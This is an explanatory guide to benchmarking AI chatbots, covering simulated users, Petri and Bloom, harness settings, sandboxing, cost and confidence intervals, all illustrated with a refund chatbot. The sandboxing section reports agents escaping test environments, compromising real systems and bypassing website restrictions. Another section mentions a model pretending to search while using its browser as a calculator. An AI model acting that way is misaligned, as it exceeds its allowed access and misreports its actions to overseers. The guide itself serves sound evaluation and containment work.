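cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two question embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The average over every pair of questions (19,900 pairs for 200 questions) is lower for a more varied suite. Majurski and Matuszek found that GPT-4.1 wrote clear and correct questions, but that they were less varied by this measure than those of most other models.

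Embeddings capture a test case's subject and wording better than they capture what it tests. A question about a kettle and one about a coat may have very different embeddings even though they test the same rule. Two questions about a kettle, one bought 29 days ago and the other 31, have almost identical embeddings but require different answers. So the shop should check diversity among the cases for each rule as well as across the whole suite.

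### Simulated customers and real ones

Realism is the hardest of these qualities to judge by reading, because a conversation can look plausible and still be easier than a real one. The best check is to have people play the same customers. Two studies in 2026 did this with τ-bench, an earlier version of τ³-bench that includes shop tasks such as returns.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who carried out 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave most of their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another.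 Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A shop that upgraded its simulated customer between two tests could mistake a rise like this for an improvement in its chatbot.

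They also had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. In tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. In tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with them 31% of the time. Some of this second gap may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulated users predicted its results less accurately for the African American Vernacular English speakers. A shop with customers from many backgrounds would miss this gap between groups if it tested only with simulated customers.

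### Generated and human-written tests

Valid questions can still be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. Language researchers often preferred the generated material to the human originals because it followed the guidelines more closely, but most models scored higher on it. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 83% of the generated negation questions correctly, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. GPT-4o ranked last of five models on the human-written negation questions but first on the generated ones.

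Majurski and Matuszek got a more favourable result when they compared generated questions with human-written ones across a dozen sets of documents. The two kinds ranked models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91, while the accuracy scores themselves had a correlation of 0.74. Their models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.1, and large differences in ability are easier to reproduce than the small differences among Gill and colleagues' five models. The 0.91 also comes from questions pooled from several generators. When GPT-4.1-mini generated all the questions, the correlation between accuracy scores fell to 0.28, because nearly every model answered almost all of them correctly.

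Long questions were a likely cause, since they tend to give away part of the answer. A generated customer who writes "I know I'm past the 30-day refund limit, but I'm still within 60 days" has already given the chatbot most of what it needs to answer. Real customers rarely quote the policy so exactly.

Both studies used models that are now old, and Koren and colleagues found that stronger generators write more consistent and complex tests. Newer models may therefore narrow the gap in difficulty between generated and human-written questions. A team can check this with little effort by adding some questions written by its own staff and comparing the scores.

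Generated tests can also find faults that existing ones miss. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tool that searches for weaknesses in models and groups similar failures into clusters. When its developers combined equal numbers of failures from the tool and from existing benchmarks, only a small fraction of the clusters contained both kinds, and many contained only failures that the tool had found. Generated and human-written tests are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

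### Exploring with Petri and measuring with Bloom

Bloom has to be told which behaviour to look for, so if the shop doesn't yet know how its chatbot might misbehave, it needs a tool for exploration, such as Anthropic's Petri. The version described in *Petri 2.0* (2026) comes with 181 seed instructions, each outlining a situation for a model called the *auditor* to act out with the target. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, or write the beginning of the target's reply and let the target continue. Graders then score each transcript for many kinds of behaviour at once.

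Bloom leaves out these ways of steering the conversation because it is meant to measure one behaviour across many scenarios. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri first and Bloom second. Petri might reveal that the shop's chatbot gives in when a customer claims a manager approved the refund. The shop could then use Bloom to write 100 scenarios about claimed approvals and see how often the chatbot gives in and under which conditions. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave under pressure, draws on both tools and adds handwritten scenarios based on documented incidents.

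### What an elicitation rate means

Suppose Bloom runs 50 conversations about refunds outside the policy, and 15 of them score 7 or more. The elicitation rate is 30%, but that is the rate among simulated customers that a model designed to make the chatbot give in, not among all the shop's customers. If only 2% of real customers press in this way, and the simulated ones resemble them closely, the rate among all customers would be 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6%. The shop can count how many customers press for refunds, but Bloom doesn't measure this.

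The stopping rule makes the rate harder to interpret. If a chatbot has a chance p of giving in at each turn, and the turns are independent, its chance of doing so within T turns is

1 − (1 − p)^T

If the chatbot has a 10% chance (p) of failing on each turn, the chance of at least one failure is 41% with a limit of five turns and 65% with a limit of ten. A test that stops at the first failure can't record whether the chatbot corrects itself in the next message. The formula uses the same p for every turn, but real conversations are less regular. When Gupta and colleagues tested whether models favour their own work, allowing more than one turn tended to lower the rate, because a model could take back its first, biased answer.

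Comparisons between models are safer if the seed stays the same. Anthropic advises treating Petri's scores as mainly relative, because the absolute values depend on how many seed instructions could provoke each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare how much four Claude models favoured their own work, and the ranking matched that of an earlier Anthropic test. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased when they changed the number of examples, the length of the conversation or the amount of reasoning by Bloom's own models, but the order of the other three shifted considerably with the amount of reasoning.

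Even a fair comparison can depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose chatbot A gives in to 40% of insistent customers and mishandles 10% of confusing purchase dates, while chatbot B gives in to 20% of the customers and mishandles 30% of the dates. If the test contains only these two kinds of scenario, A has the lower overall failure rate only when more than half of them involve confusing dates.

| Mix of scenarios | Chatbot A fails | Chatbot B fails |
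|---|---|---|
| 80% insistent customers, 20% confusing dates | 34% | 22% |
| 20% insistent customers, 80% confusing dates | 16% | 28% |

The shop would choose B after the first test and A after the second. It needs the separate rates and some idea of how often its customers have each problem.

### Starting from real conversations

To estimate how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, a tester can start from what users have already written. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these forecasts with the rates after release.

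Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test prompts, real messages chosen because they had caused trouble before, did so in seven. This shows that selecting for difficulty, which Bloom also does, makes tests worse at predicting such changes. It doesn't show how well models write tests, because the usual prompts came from real users.

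The forecasts also had large errors. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories than a guess that nothing would change. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of the model using its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, when the true figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked.

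Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, at least for general chat. For a refund chatbot, the shop's own messages from the past few months would be a much better source.

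Past conversations can't show how the chatbot would handle a returns policy that starts next month, and they contain few examples of rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. OpenAI developed harder tests from failures it saw while using a long-running model internally, and found that improvements on those tests also led to safer behaviour in use. The shop could similarly put a single complaint about a wrongly refused gift in a seed file as the example and generate 50 related cases.

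## Running a benchmark suite

The shop now has 200 questions in five versions each. To run them, the tester has to choose settings, set limits and decide how to handle errors. These choices can change a model's score by more than the difference between two competing models' scores.

### From stored question to score

Inspect and Moonshot split the work in similar ways. Inspect's basic unit is the *task*, which combines a dataset, one or more *solvers* that produce the reply, and a *scorer* that grades it. Moonshot's basic unit is the *recipe*, and several recipes make a *cookbook*.

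| Job | Inspect | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the test cases | Dataset | Dataset |
| Add wording around the question | Solver | Prompt template |
| Reach the target system | Model provider | Connector |
| Grade the replies | Scorer | Metric |
| Tie these together | Task | Recipe |

With separate parts, the shop can swap the model and leave the questions and the grader alone.

A run begins when the harness loads the items. In Inspect, each item has an input (the headphones question), a target (the criterion) and optional metadata, where the shop can note which rule the question tests and which version it is. This is also the easiest time to look for faulty items, which care later in the run can't make up for. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

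The harness then puts each question into a prompt template. For a bare model, the template might add an instruction to end the answer with a single letter. The shop's chatbot already has its own instructions, so the template should pass on only the customer's words.

The platform then calls the target system. If each reply takes ten seconds, making 3,000 calls one at a time takes more than eight hours, while making 20 at a time takes 25 minutes. Sending more at once shortens the run until the provider starts rejecting calls that exceed its rate limit.

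If the chatbot uses tools, the harness needs somewhere safe to run them. Inspect can run commands in a *sandbox*, usually a container with its own files and programs, which the harness deletes afterwards. The shop's sandbox would hold a copy of the order database and a fake payment service. Every trial needs a fresh copy. Otherwise the chatbot might refund the headphones in the first trial and rightly decline in the second because the order was already refunded, and the two trials would seem to contradict each other.

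Anthropic distinguishes the *transcript*, the full record of a trial, from the *outcome*, the state of the environment at the end. The log should include both, because a chatbot's reply alone doesn't show whether the chatbot sent money.

A harness should save each reply before calling the grader. If the shop later finds that a criterion was wrong, it can regrade the stored replies without paying for new ones, and Inspect has a command for this. The last step is to aggregate the scores. In Inspect, which calls repeated trials *epochs*, a *reducer* first combines the three trials of each input into one score, such as their mean, and a metric then averages these scores over the inputs.

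### When a call fails

Some of the 3,000 calls will return no usable answer. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, saw many kinds of failure when it tested the same open models through different providers. Some providers rejected calls because of rate limits. Others returned empty replies or cut them off well before the maximum length they advertised. A few calls ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it reached the output limit.

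Suppose 150 of the shop's calls time out, and the grader passes 2,565 of the other 2,850 replies.

| Treatment of the 150 timeouts | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 2,565 of 3,000 (85.5%) |
| Leave them out | 2,565 of 2,850 (90.0%) |
| Rerun them with more time; 90 turn out right | 2,655 of 3,000 (88.5%) |

Counting timeouts as wrong answers mixes the speed of the service with the quality of the advice. Leaving them out biases the score unless they occur at random, which they probably don't. A model that reasons before it answers takes longest on awkward cases, such as the part-opened bundle, so leaving out timeouts removes hard questions and inflates the chatbot's score. Rerunning the timed-out questions costs a little more but gives the best estimate.

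The bias grows when the shop compares models. Suppose two models are each right in 90% of the replies they finish, but one times out on 1% of calls and the other on 8%. If timeouts count as wrong, the scores are 89.1% and 82.8%. A reader would conclude that the second model gives worse advice, even though its provider might just be busier.

A timeout is sometimes a real failure. If customers give up after a minute, a reply that takes two minutes is no use to them, so the shop should set the limit at one minute and report late replies separately from wrong ones.

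When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried each failed call up to three times and scored it as a failure if it still failed, because the providers' reliability was part of what it wanted to measure. For the model scores on its public site, it instead clears nearly all errors before reporting anything.

By default, Inspect stops a run when an item raises an error. The tester can instead set a tolerance for errors, and can resume a stopped run without repeating the finished items. Inspect still scores an item that reaches a time or length limit, and records in the log that the limit was reached. A tester who doesn't check the log for these records will report unfinished answers as wrong.

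### How far settings move a score

The published measurements come mostly from programming and science tests. Epoch AI compared providers and also collected results on prompts and on *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) varied the computer resources available to the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus kept the settings fixed and measured how much the score still varied, using 60,000 runs with three models and two scaffolds.

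| What changed | Test | Difference in score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 74% to 80% | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Up to 11% for GPT-5, 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch AI |
| Programming interface to the model | τ-bench (customer service) | 23 points, according to the developer MiniMax | Epoch AI |
| Memory and processor limits | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 6 points | Anthropic |
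| Memory limit | SWE-bench (programming) | 1.54 points | Anthropic |
| Nothing except which run counts | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |

Each figure covers only a few models, and the largest figures are extremes. Epoch AI saw the same 74 to 80% range when it repeated runs with identical settings, because GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so that row isn't evidence that the prompt affected scores.

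Prompts matter less than they used to for simple questions, but they still matter for agents. A prompt that doesn't specify the answer format can lower a model's score regardless of its ability, because a scoring program that searches for "Answer: C" will miss "I'd go with the third option". Epoch AI compared four popular implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that each worded the prompt differently, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1.

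*Temperature* controls how much chance there is in the model's choice of words. A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and at temperature T it picks that token with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Suppose the only candidates are "credit", with a score of 2, and "refund", with a score of 1. The model writes "credit" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, approaching 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The shop should test at the temperature it uses for customers, because a test at zero would miss the occasional "refund".

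The *reasoning effort* setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. More effort usually raises scores and costs, by amounts that depend on the subject. The tester also has to check that the setting reaches the service running the model. In Epoch AI's comparison, the intermediary OpenRouter failed to pass the setting correctly to Amazon's service, so one model performed the same at all three effort levels. Someone who ran only one level could not have detected the mistake from the average score.

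The number of attempts changes what the score means. *Pass@k* is the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If a model is right 60% of the time, its pass@3 is 94% (1 − 0.4³), assuming the attempts are independent. The majority of the three is right 65% of the time, and the mean score stays at 60%. The 94% may matter to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, but a customer who receives one reply has a 60% chance of a correct answer.

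Many companies can host an open model, and the choice of provider strongly affects benchmark results. Providers may run the same model at lower numerical precision, accept less text or introduce bugs. Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than established models. This is a problem for independent testers, who want to publish results as soon as a model comes out.

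### Different replies at temperature zero

A model often gives different replies to the same question even at temperature zero, where it always takes the highest-scoring token. One reason, according to the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is that providers process requests in batches.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. On a machine that keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model does an enormous number of additions for every token. The hardware may group them differently depending on how many other customers' requests are in the batch.

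The differences usually change nothing, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one ranks first. The reply might then open with "Unfortunately" instead of "Good news", which changes the rest of the reply. An agent has many more chances to diverge, because one changed command can lead it to a different file and then to a different plan. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points between runs even at temperature zero. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

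Setting the temperature to zero is therefore no substitute for repeated trials. The shop's three trials per version would still be worth running.

### Memory limits and infrastructure noise

Anthropic discovered the memory effect by accident. Its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the maximum, so a brief spike in memory use killed the container. The leaderboard's system allowed brief spikes.

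Anthropic then ran the whole benchmark under six sets of resource limits, with the same Claude model and harness each time. Under strict limits, 5.8% of tasks hit infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, the rate fell to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the range of chance because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Removing the limits altogether cut infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost four points, so fewer crashes can account for less than half of the gain. The rest came from methods that only work with plenty of memory. In one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has started writing its solution. Other models don't need the packages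 because they write the mathematics themselves.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher cut-off, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a cut-off at three times the recommended resources met that condition. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Its staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic to the model, but they didn't measure this formally.

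A refund chatbot uses little memory, so the shop can mostly ignore this effect. The connection to the order database can cause a similar problem. If the database slows down every evening, the same chatbot may fail more often in an evening run than in a morning one.

### NIST's draft and the Network's guide

Two official documents from 2026 describe how to control such choices. NIST published one of them, a draft titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), on 30 January. It covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's AI centre listed no final version in its early December updates.

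According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft describes automated benchmarks as best suited to structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and less suited to subjective or changing tasks. The draft focuses on models' capabilities. Princeton University researchers, commenting in March, urged NIST to give reliability equal standing, arguing that accuracy alone is "necessary but insufficient". Reliability would matter to the shop, which needs a chatbot that gets the policy right every day.

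The Network's guide builds on the draft and gives outside testers more specific instructions. Its firmest rule is to tune on one set of items and report results from another, and it calls breaking this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, then 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30% for the reported result. The guide says the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage.

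If the shop's developers rewrote the chatbot's instructions until it passed all 200 questions, the final score would mainly show how thoroughly they had fixed its answers to those questions. Reserving a quarter of the questions for the final run would leave only 50 to report on. The shop would do better to tune on a separate batch of old customer messages and keep all 200 questions for the final run. If it does split the 200, every version of a question has to go into the same set. Otherwise the developers will tune on one wording of the headphones question and report on another.

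The Network also recommends that testers alternate between short debugging runs and larger validation runs until the results look sensible, and only then pay for the full run. The shop needs only ten questions to discover that its template drops the purchase date, or that the log doesn't record refunds. For a well-known benchmark, the tester can compare an early run with the developer's published score. A large gap may mean that the provider is serving the model badly.

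According to the guide, testers should keep complete logs of the target and the grader, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the code. They should label each log as debugging, development or final run. Without labels, somebody can easily pick the best of five attempts and report it as the only one. Testers can also guard against this through *preregistration*, which means agreeing on the experiments and drafting the form of the report before they start.

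The test needs a version number too. In the guide's scheme, version 1.0.0 becomes 1.0.1 after a bug fix, 1.1.0 after an addition and 2.0.0 after a major redesign. Even a bug fix can change the score, so if the shop corrects a criterion that counted from delivery instead of purchase, it should regrade the old logs before comparing this month's chatbot with last month's.

### Identical settings or the best ones

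Suppose the shop wants to know whether a newer model would make a better chatbot. The shop's staff spent months adjusting the chatbot's instructions to the quirks of the old model. Testing both models with those instructions could therefore underestimate how well the new one would do with instructions adjusted to it.

The Network says that outputs should be graded the same way for every model, but that the settings used to produce them should depend on the question. Identical settings show which model does better under those settings, while testing what a model can do requires settings that suit it. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for agents. A standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but measuring the limits of the best ones requires the leading agent products. Those products are harder to reproduce, and building a scaffold for each model risks overfitting to the test.

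Anthropic's memory experiment suggests that even identical settings favour some models over others. A tight memory limit favours models that tend to write lean code, and a generous one favours models that tend to use large packages.

As a workable compromise, the shop could give each model the same two days of work on its instructions, using the same tuning questions, and then run both on the reserved 200. It could also report the result with the old instructions, to show what would happen if it switched models and changed nothing else.

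### What a run costs

Providers charge by the token, usually more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. This example assumes round prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The chatbot reads 3,000 tokens of instructions, policy and question, and writes 150. The grader reads 600 and writes 200.

| Part of the 3,000-reply run | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reads | 9 million | $18.00 |
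| Chatbot writes | 0.45 million | $4.50 |
| Grader reads | 1.8 million | $3.60 |
| Grader writes | 0.6 million | $6.00 |
| Total | 11.85 million | $32.10 |

If the chatbot also reasons for 2,000 tokens before each reply, the total nearly triples to about $92. Conversations cost even more, because the model normally rereads the whole conversation at each turn. With ten turns and 200 new tokens per exchange, the chatbot reads 39,000 tokens, 13 times as many as for a single question. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the increase.

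At these prices the shop has little reason to economize, but testers who run agents on long tasks, or dozens of models on many benchmarks, must save money. GPQA-Diamond results are usually averages of 8 to 32 runs, but to save money, Epoch AI used four when it compared providers. The Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

The simplest way to save money is to run a random subset of the questions. Running 50 of the 200 costs a quarter as much and roughly doubles the margin of error. It can also miss whole rules. If four of the 200 questions concern bundles, a random 50 will include none of them 31% of the time. Drawing a fixed number of questions from each rule ensures that every rule is covered, though one question per rule gives little information about performance on that rule. Cutting the trials from three to one keeps every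 question, but the shop can no longer tell which answers would change between trials.

*Adaptive testing* chooses each question in the light of earlier answers, as some school and language exams do. It relies on *item response theory*, a statistical account of how test-takers and questions interact. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

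P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The tester first estimates the difficulty of every question from other models' results. The program then estimates the new model's ability, picks the question that would give the most information about it, updates the estimate and repeats until the estimate is precise enough. The information a question gives is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.05 when it is 95%, so one well-matched question gives about as much information as five easy ones.

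Adaptive testing can use fewer questions because it assumes that a single number describes the model. A chatbot might handle dates perfectly and bundles badly, and an ability score would blend the two. A question with a wrong reference answer also looks very hard, because good models fail it, so the program may keep choosing it for the strongest ones. An adaptive test of a good chatbot would also skip the easy questions, so it could fail to detect that the chatbot sometimes refuses a refund on an unopened kettle bought three days ago, which is what the shop most needs to know.

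### Keeping a test away from real systems

A chatbot that only writes text can do little harm during a test, but an agent with tools can act on anything its environment can reach. In several tests in 2026, agents reached further than the testers intended.

PYMNTS reported that by late July, OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. That month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

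In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. The company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). These incidents didn't all have the same cause. An open connection is a mistake in the set-up, but an agent can submit a real form even when the set-up works as planned, if the plan gives it access to live websites.

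The same month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice aimed mainly at organizations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, limiting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and routing them through a monitored gateway. Organizations should also discard infrastructure after one use and assume in their planning that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. After an incident, they should check the containment before letting agents resume.

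Restricting internet access also helps prevent inflated scores, since an agent may find a benchmark's answers online. Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor, a maker of programming tools, restricted internet access and hid the code's history.

However, isolation makes a test less like ordinary use. An agent that works from saved copies of web pages never encounters a login screen, a changed layout or a site that is down. The shop can use the fake payment service to check whether the chatbot tries to send money it shouldn't, but not whether the real service would have blocked the payment. A member of staff can check that separately by making a few transactions on a test account.

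## How much a set of test results can show

Suppose 2,700 of the shop's 3,000 replies pass, a score of 90%, and assume for now that every grade is right. The score still has a margin of error, and its size depends on what the shop wants to claim.

### These questions, or all questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items of the same kind.

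Benchmark accuracy is enough if the shop only wants to know whether new instructions have made the chatbot worse at the same 200 questions. Customers will mostly ask other questions, so the shop needs generalized accuracy to say how well the chatbot will answer those.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the arithmetic for both. The score on question i has two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

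Here xᵢ is the chatbot's long-run success rate on that question and εᵢ is the luck of one trial. If the chatbot gets the headphones question right 80% of the time, x is 0.8, and on a trial that passes, ε is 0.2. With n unrelated questions and K trials of each, the variance of the average score is

Var(average) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] ÷ K) ÷ n

Var(x) measures how much the success rate differs between questions, and E[σ²] is the average variance between trials of the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so Var(x) drops out and only the variance between trials remains.

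The square root of this variance is the *standard error*. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score and will contain the true value in about 95% of such tests. If each question gets one pass-or-fail reply and the pass rate is p, the standard error for generalized accuracy is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With n = 200 unrelated questions and a 90% pass rate, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the margin is 4.2 points either way.

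Smaller tests show much less. IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If a chatbot passes 27 of 30, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. (The simple formula works badly on so few items, so this range comes from a variant called the Wilson interval.)

All these margins assume that the questions are a random draw from the wider population. If the shop's staff wrote all 200 from memory and forgot to include any about gifts, the interval doesn't account for the omission. A random sample of old customer messages would meet the assumption much better.

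### Variants and repeated trials

If the shop treated its 3,000 replies as independent, it would report a margin of error of 1.1 points, which is far too small. The replies come from 200 questions, and a chatbot that misunderstands the rule on bundles will probably fail several versions of the same bundle question.

Take one reply to each of the 1,000 inputs first. They form 200 groups of five versions. Statisticians measure the resemblance within groups with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the versions pass and fail independently and 1 if all five always share the same result. For groups of m, the *design effect* is

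1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of inputs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated inputs that would give the same precision. With ρ at 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,000 inputs have an effective sample size of about 294.

| Correlation within groups | Effective sample | Margin at a 90% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
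| 0.2 | 556 | 2.5 points |
| 0.6 | 294 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 200 | 4.2 points |

The shop can estimate ρ from its own results. The effect of grouping varies widely between published benchmarks. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with *clustered* ones, which allow for groups, on results from Anthropic models. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about the same precision as 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered errors from evaluation results. The methods are decades old, but evaluators had lacked a standard, tested implementation.

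If ρ is 0.6, running each version three times cuts the margin from 3.4 points to 3.3 at best. Differences between questions then account for 60% of the variance, and more variants or trials can't reduce that part, so even an unlimited number of both would leave the margin at 3.2 points. The shop would do better to ask 400 different questions once each, which would give a margin of 2.9 points.

The 3,000 replies are enough to estimate the chatbot's success rate on these exact 1,000 inputs to within 0.7 points at worst. The same run gives a much less precise estimate of its success rate with customers.

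Repeating questions helps more when the chatbot often gets the same question right on some trials and wrong on others. Miller works through a case where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the temperature reduces the noise between repeated trials, but it can increase the variance between questions and change the score itself. In a true-or-false test where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a temperature of zero turns every chance above 50% into certain success and every chance below it into certain failure. Repeated trials then give identical results, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances are instead spread evenly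 from a third to 100%, the average score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero, without any gain in the model's knowledge. Miller advises changing the temperature only to study the model at the new setting.

### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version is

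log(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)) = θ − bᵢ, with bᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ²

Here pᵢ is the chance of a right answer to question i, θ is the system's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. Adaptive testing uses the same curve. The model is "mixed" because it treats ability as a fixed number to estimate and the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. A chatbot with θ = 2.2 would have a 90% chance on a question of average difficulty, 55% on a hard one with b = 2 and 98.5% on an easy one with b = −2. The chatbot's generalized accuracy is its average chance over the whole bell curve. The shop could add a second random term for each version of a question, so that the model would treat the five versions as related.

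Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, mixed models gave similar accuracy scores to plain averages but narrower confidence intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a simple average that ignored the structure of the repeated trials gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. An average that accounted for that structure gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals that were much too wide, because it included uncertainty from the choice of questions even though the questions were fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on questions of that kind in general.

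The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. The narrow interval may be misleading if the difficulties don't follow a bell curve, for example because a tenth of the criteria are wrong and every system fails those questions. There are some ways to check the statistical model's assumptions, and its difficulty estimates can help identify suspect questions. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

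Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task, while on the logic task the models were more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. A developer could look for the table questions that cause trouble, but the logic results suggest the models are more generally inconsistent on that task.

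*HiBayES* (2025) offers software for a related approach, which fits multilevel models using Bayesian statistics. A shop with one chatbot and 200 questions may not need either approach, because it can account for the grouping of replies by question by averaging the 15 replies to each question and then calculating the standard error from the 200 averages.

### Comparing two chatbots

When two systems answer the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. Suppose a new chatbot passes 180 of 200 questions and the old one passes 170, each giving one reply per question. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the difference is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of 6.5 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

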